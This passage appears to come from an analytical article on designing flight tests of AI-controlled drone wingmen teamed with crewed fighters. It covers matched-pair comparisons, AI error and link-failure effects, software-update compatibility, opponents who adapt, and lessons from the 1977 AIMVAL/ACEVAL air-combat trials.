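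These aims are sensible for a first large exercise, but they concern the link, the commands and the pilots' confidence more than the benefit to the mission. Greater trust is also an improvement only if the drones are reliable enough to justify it.

The effect of adding four drones is hard to measure in a large exercise because many other aircraft also affect the outcome. If Emerald Flag repeats a similar mission on several days, planners could randomly choose which days include the drones. The Air Force has not announced such a comparison, and by 5 December it had published no results.

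### Why no comparison has appeared

No published flight test appears to compare a pilot and an AI-controlled wingman with a crewed baseline. Secrecy is one likely reason, since an enemy could learn from a good comparison how much the wingman adds and when it stops helping. TWZ points out that the extent of classified teaming tests with the F-22 is unknown, so the Air Force may have made comparisons that outsiders can't see. Any that used F-22s and YFQ-44As must be recent, though, because an F-22 pilot first controlled a YFQ-44A in flight in October 2026.

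The aircraft are also at an early stage. Within two weeks in February 2026, the YFQ-42A first flew with Collins's mission software, the YFQ-44A began tests with inert weapons, and an official revealed that the YFQ-44A had flown with two different autonomy programs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon*. The U.S. Air Force held its April exercise at Edwards to develop tactics and procedures. A comparison made before those tactics are settled could soon be out of date.

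That is a good reason to postpone the comparison used to decide a purchase. It is still worth flying some baseline flights, because a few early pairs would help testers plan the larger test.

The third probable reason is that aircraft are scarce. Only four of the drones went to Emerald Flag. They can't refuel in flight, and the trip of about 1,785 miles required special clearances and almost certainly crewed chase planes, Trevithick and Altman report. Every sortie flown for a comparison is one that engineers can't use to test weapons or software.

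Scarcity explains much less about the L-29s. The Operator Performance Laboratory (2024), the University of Iowa group that flies them, notes that jets with a pilot aboard avoid many of the US restrictions on uncrewed flight. Incentives may matter more there, since a company that pays for its own demonstration has little to gain from a baseline flight that might show no improvement.

### Turning the F-22 flight into a matched pair

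The October 2026 flight of the F-22 and YFQ-44A would have been a comparison if the same pilot had flown one more sortie in the same F-22 without the drone. That is the right baseline because Wilsbach's claim was about the advantage teaming gives a pilot.

The mission could be to stop simulated intruders from crossing a defended line. As in the Iowa trials, the intruders would exist only in software. The software would send data on them to both aircraft, and the intruders would react by the same rules in both sorties. Two intruders might be too easy for an F-22, so testers should use simulator runs to find a number at which the pilot alone succeeds about 60% of the time.

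Each sortie might include four intercepts, half as many as the L-29 test cases in one flight. The plan would then be:

- **Order:** a coin toss decides whether the pilot flies alone or with the drone first.
- **Scenarios:** the second sortie uses equally difficult versions of the four intercepts from the first.
- **Held constant:** the F-22's fuel and simulated missiles, the software versions and the rules for firing.
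- **Left to the pilot:** route, use of radar and, in the team sortie, what to ask of the drone.
- **Main measure:** the share of intercepts in which no intruder crosses the line, which scorers calculate from recorded tracks.
- **Supporting measures:** a workload rating after each intercept, the number of orders the pilot had to repeat and the smallest distance between the aircraft.

These two sorties would produce four matched pairs. That is too few for a statistically significant result, but enough to show whether the mission was too easy or the pilot was too busy to use the drone.

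Detecting a rise from 60% to 80%, as in the earlier 40-pair example, would take about 57 independent pairs. With four intercepts per sortie and the earlier correlation of 0.2 between pairs flown by the same pilot, each pilot's four pairs count as 2.5 independent pairs. Testers would therefore need 23 pilots, 46 F-22 sorties and 23 drone sorties.

Four drones, each flying one sortie a week, could fly 23 sorties in six weeks. Finding 23 F-22 pilots who have practised enough with the drone would probably take longer, since in its October announcement the Air Force mentioned only one who had directed it in flight.

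## When a result holds beyond the test

A comparison with 23 F-22 pilots would estimate what teaming adds for those pilots, with one version of the software, against one set of simulated intruders. Squadrons will have other pilots and newer software, and their enemies will have looked for the AI wingman's weaknesses, so the gain may shrink or turn into a loss. A good test report contains signs of whether it will.

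### Crews, cockpits and missions like those in service

Five conditions make it more likely that a measured gain will carry over:

| Condition | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|
| Crews have trained to a steady level | The team's scores are still rising in the last flights |
| The pilots are typical users | Test pilots or hand-picked volunteers fly every mission |
| Pilots use the interface that squadrons will get | A borrowed tablet or an engineer on the radio does part of its job |
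| Missions are neither too easy nor impossible | Both arrangements win, or lose, nearly every time |
| The safety pilot does none of the team's work | The safety pilot's warnings or control inputs help the mission |

Unusually good pilots may get more from the AI than squadron pilots will, or they may do so well alone that the AI wingman adds little. *How Well Do The Military Services Perform Jointly In Combat?* (1984), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, criticises a test of the heat-seeking Maverick missile in which four better-than-average pilots flew every mission, mostly in excellent weather and over one small target area. The testers praised the missile's "impressive capabilities" but did not fully report that pilots had too much to do on totally cloudy days. Four pilots are also too few to show how much a result varies from person to person.

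The interface matters because a team's performance usually depends on the details of how and when the human and the machine interact. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, found no theory for choosing these details, so they recommend early experiments with actual operators or close substitutes. A gain measured with a wingman controlled by tablet is therefore weak evidence of a gain with one that takes spoken orders.

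The gain can also change with mission difficulty. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), teams with an "AI" member did worse than all-human teams, and the gap grew as the task became harder. A human expert secretly controlled the "AI", so poor software can't explain the gap. Testers who fly only easy missions could miss this kind of drop in performance, so it is safer to fly missions at two or more levels of difficulty and report the gain at each.

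A safety pilot aboard an AI-flown wingman can help the team without touching the controls. If the safety pilot calls out an intruder that the AI has missed, the score reflects help that the team won't have in service. Testers should therefore log the safety pilot's radio calls as well as any takeovers. They should count a mission as failed if a takeover prevented an accident. A takeover that only enforces a rule of the test range is harder to score, so testers should report the result with and without those missions.

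### When the AI is wrong or the link fails

Take an invented team that wins 20 more missions in every 100 than the pilot alone when the AI is right, and 40 fewer when it is wrong. If *e* is the share of missions in which the AI is wrong, the net gain in percentage points is:

20(1 − *e*) − 40*e* = 20 − 60*e*

| Missions in which the AI is wrong | Net gain |
|---|---|
| None | +20 |
| 10% | +14 |
| One in three | 0 |
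| 40% | −4 |

If the AI makes no errors during a test, testers will measure a net gain of +20, even if the AI will be wrong so often in combat that pilots would do better alone. The error rate is also the number most likely to change outside the test, because an enemy will use jamming and decoys to raise it. Testers should therefore report the gain when the AI is right separately from the loss when it is wrong, so that readers can work out the net gain for whatever error rate they expect.

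The loss is hard to estimate from a small test. At a 10% error rate, only about six of 57 pairs would include an error. If the team wins two fewer of those six missions than the pilot alone, the estimated loss is 33 percentage points and the estimated break-even error rate is 38%. If it wins three fewer, the estimates are 50 points and 29%.

Inserting extra AI errors in a simulator would provide more data, but it would also make pilots more suspicious, which could reduce both the gain when the AI is right and the loss when it is wrong. A partial solution is to give each pilot a long series of ordinary missions with one error at a random point. Each pilot then provides only one pair with an error, so the test needs many pilots.

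Several wingmen can also fail at once. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly at the same moment. If four wingmen each make an error in 10% of missions, and the errors are independent, all four will fail together in one mission in 10,000. If they share a single flaw, all four could fail together in one mission in ten. A test with one wingman would measure the same 10% in both cases, so it can't show what will happen to a pilot who directs four.

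Lost links need the same treatment as errors. If the link fails in a further 10% of the missions in the example, and the team does 20 points worse than the pilot alone in those, the net gain falls from 14 points to 10. The Department of Defense includes failure-path testing among its recommended practices for autonomous systems. Testers can cut the link at random times without telling the pilot, and record how long the pilot takes to notice and what the wingman does in the meantime. If the cause is enemy jamming, they should apply the same jamming to the solo flight, since it may also disrupt the lone pilot's radar and radio.

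### A better AI can make a worse team

A software update can change the result even if it makes the AI more accurate. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) had online workers play a game judging whether objects were defective. For each object, a worker could accept an AI's verdict, which earned 4 cents if right and cost 16 cents if wrong, or "compute" the answer, which was always correct but earned nothing.

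The AI was right 80% of the time, so workers who always accepted its verdict would earn nothing on average. To make money, they had to learn which objects it got wrong, such as blue squares. After 75 of the 150 rounds, the researchers raised its accuracy to 85%. For some workers, the new version made no new errors (it might now fail only on small blue squares, for example), and they did better than before. For others, it made errors on objects the old version had judged correctly, and they did worse than workers whose AI had received no update.

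A worker who knew all the old version's errors would accept 80 of every 100 verdicts and earn 80 × 4 = 320 cents. In the worst case, all 15 of the new version's errors fall among the 80 verdicts the worker still accepts. The worker then earns only 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents per 100 verdicts until noticing the change.

The same could happen to a pilot. If the old software often mistook decoys for real targets at low altitude, the pilot would have learned to check its low-altitude targets. If an update fixed this fault but introduced a smaller one at high altitude, the new errors would occur where the pilot no longer checks.

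The workers' results stabilised again after the update, so the damage may be partly temporary. Pilots in combat will get fewer chances to relearn, but they can practise in a simulator first. Workers in the game also had no way to judge an object themselves except by computing the answer, whereas a pilot can often check a wingman's report against other information.

Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, asked 252 people to match historical portraits with help from one of two face-recognition programs, and switched between the programs at random without telling them. Participants did no better than chance at telling whether the program had changed since the previous photo. On its own, the newer program found 76% of the correct matches, compared with 54% for the older one. People found 63% with the newer program and 56% with the older one, and were no less likely to pick a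 wrong match when using the newer one.

This improvement doesn't contradict Bansal and colleagues, because each participant saw only eight sets of results, too few to form strong expectations that an update could violate. The experiment does show that a team may improve much less than its AI does, so testers can't predict the new team score by adding the AI's gain in accuracy to the old one.

People may also be slow to revise what they expect. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people repeatedly saw whether an AI had been right and then estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67% of trials, the estimate didn't change. Biswas and colleagues point out that some people may have changed their minds slightly without moving the slider. Either way, a pilot's unchanged trust rating after an update is poor evidence that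 the AI's behaviour is unchanged.

### Which pairs to fly again

Testers can't refly everything after each update, but they can't assume the old result still holds. Bansal and colleagues' compatibility score is a useful starting point. It is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. The score can be low even when overall accuracy improves. Bansal and colleagues retrained one program for predicting hospital deaths on more data, and its overall performance rose, but it got wrong 60% of the cases the old version had got right.

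For a flying team, testers could run both versions of the AI through every earlier scenario in a simulator and have experts judge their actions. They would then refly these pairs with pilots:

- every pair in which the old version was right and the new one is wrong;
- every pair in which the old version was wrong and the new one is right, because pilots may keep checking for an error that has gone;
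- every other pair in which the wingman does something noticeably different, such as turning the other way;
- a random sample of the rest, in case the simulator missed a change.

After a software update, testers should refly both flights of each pair they repeat, because the pilots' solo performance may have changed too. If the update changes the interface or how the pilot and the AI divide the tasks, testers should refly the whole set.

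In a test with 40 pairs, the old version might be right in 30 and the new one in 34, including 27 of the original 30. The compatibility score is then 27/30, or 90%, with three new errors and seven corrections. If the wingman also behaves noticeably differently in five other pairs, testers would refly the 15 changed pairs and perhaps five of the remaining 25, for a total of 20, half the original test. When they average the results, they should count each of the five sampled pairs five times, because it represents five of the 25.

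Pilots should also see how an update changes the AI before they fly with it. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, had people correct a simple agent that moved around a grid, then judge whether an update had improved it. People tended to assume it had. They judged better after watching the old and new versions side by side in a situation where the two versions' scores differed most. But if test pilots get such a briefing and squadron pilots don't, the test will overstate how well squadrons cope with the update.

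### Opponents who learn

Opponents can also change during a test. The clearest example comes from two US air-combat trials in 1977, which involved no AI. Navy F-14s and Air Force F-15s, then the newest American fighters, fought F-5Es over the Nevada desert. The F-5Es, which were small and much cheaper, stood in for the Soviet MiG-21. Computers tracked the aircraft and scored simulated missile shots.

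The first trial, the Air Intercept Missile Evaluation (AIMVAL), compared five designs for a short-range missile because Congress wanted the two services to agree on one. The second, the Air Combat Evaluation (ACEVAL), examined how the number of aircraft on each side affects a fight. Its 720 valid trials ranged from one aircraft against one to four against four, and in some, one side outnumbered the other two to one. The two evaluations took almost 5,900 sorties and cost about $150 million, according to *The Coming Close Air Support Fly-Off* (Fino, 2017).

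Many of the same crews fought each other for most of the year and kept inventing new tactics. Fino, an Air Force officer, writes that each side countered the other's ideas, so neither kept an advantage for long. Early in ACEVAL, four F-15s needed more than 100 radio calls to divide up their targets, and their pilots worked throughout the trials to simplify the process. A comparison made in the first month would have measured a different way of fighting from one made in the last month.

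Some of the new tactics were useful only in the test. GAO found that the crews had no mission, such as defending an airbase, so they concentrated on the score for kills and losses. They could also escape into a "safe" area beside the range. Among F-14s and F-15s, aircraft that didn't break off the fight had loss rates at least twice as high as those that did, and among F-5Es the rate was five times as high. The plan had included escort missions, but crews ignored the escort task because it earned them nothing, and the testers dropped it.

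Opponents who meet the same AI wingman every day will look for its habits. If it always breaks left under attack, the team might gain 30 points in the first half of a test and only 10 in the second. The average of 20 would describe neither half, and 10 would probably be the better forecast for a long war. Testers should report how the gain changes over time. They can also let opponents study recordings between pairs, while giving them the same briefing before both flights of each pair. Bringing in new opponents at the end would help explain a decline. If the gain returns to 30 points against pilots who have never met the wingman, the earlier opponents had probably learned to beat it.

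### Why people disputed the results

The test range was only 30 miles across, so pilots had to identify each target by sight before firing. This removed much of the F-14's and F-15's advantage in long-range radar. Frederick Blesse, a retired general, described a typical result in Air Force Magazine (1977). An F-14 fired from ten miles but had to keep its radar on the target for about 25 seconds to guide the missile. After 18 or 19 seconds, the F-5E's pilot saw the F-14 and fired a missile that needed no guidance. Both aircraft were "destroyed" within moments of each other.

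Blesse thought the AIMVAL rules helped the F-5Es, which took off last and so knew the number and type of opponents they would meet. He concluded that all US fighters needed longer-range missiles and a television sight like the F-14's. He was then advising the head of Grumman, which made the F-14. That is a reason to check his argument, though the Air Force and Navy later gave priority to a longer-range missile.

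GAO suspected that ACEVAL's results were biased in favor of the F-14s and F-15s. Testers declared 51% of the four-against-four trials invalid, compared with about 30% of the smaller ones, often because the equipment had lost data. The F-14s and F-15s did worst in the invalid trials, so discarding those trials probably made these aircraft look better. F-15 crews said they held back in large fights to avoid overloading the recording system.

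ACEVAL's main finding was that the two sides' losses became more equal as the fights got larger. In the early 1980s, a group of Pentagon critics known as the Reformers used this to argue for large numbers of cheap fighters, since one F-15 cost as much as four F-5s. Others used the same trials to argue for better aircraft and missiles. One general thought they showed a need for both higher quality and greater quantity. GAO doubted that the test could support either side of the debate.

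### Can a comparison settle a policy question?

Fino doubts that comparison tests will settle arguments that computer models and expert opinion can't, as their supporters hope. He argues that people shape test data when they choose what to measure, which rules to apply and which flights to count, so opposing sides can read the same numbers differently. In most of science, independent groups reduce this problem by repeating the work with other methods. Outsiders can rarely do this in military testing, because the services control the aircraft and keep many of the results secret. Fino expected the A-10 and F-35 comparison to intensify the debate about those aircraft whatever it found, and the dispute over its results supports that prediction.

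The history of AIMVAL and ACEVAL fits much of Fino's argument, but it also shows the limits of the designers' influence. The Air Force had expected its F-15 to beat the F-5E easily, but the trials showed that a simple jet with a modern missile could destroy the F-15. In response, the services shelved their advanced short-range missile designs and sped up work on the AMRAAM, a longer-range missile that lets the pilot turn away sooner. GAO also identified likely biases from the trials' records. Every test reflects its designers' choices, but some choices distort the results much more than others, and outsiders with access to the data can often tell which.

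A good comparison can settle a narrow question that both sides of a dispute accept in advance, such as whether a wingman raises a pilot's success rate by at least 10 percentage points in a given mission. How many wingmen to buy also depends on budgets, likely wars and acceptable losses, so a comparison can't settle that. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that testers and operators work out the key measures together early, since good technical scores may not mean good performance in service. It would also help if each side wrote down beforehand what result would change its mind.

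### A checklist for published results

A result may be correct even if the report leaves some of these questions unanswered, but each gap is a reason to doubt that the gain will carry over:

- What was the baseline, and did both flights of each pair start under the same conditions?
- How many pilots took part, and were they typical users who had finished learning the system?
- Did they use the interface and software version that squadrons have now?
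- How often did the AI make errors or the link fail, and what was the gain or loss in those missions?
- Did opponents have time to learn the wingman's habits, and did the gain last?
- What did the safety pilots do?
- How many flights did the testers discard, and which arrangement was doing better in them?
- Did the testers choose the main measure before flying, and would winning on that measure mean winning the mission?
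- Who designed the test, who benefits from the result, and can anyone else examine the data?
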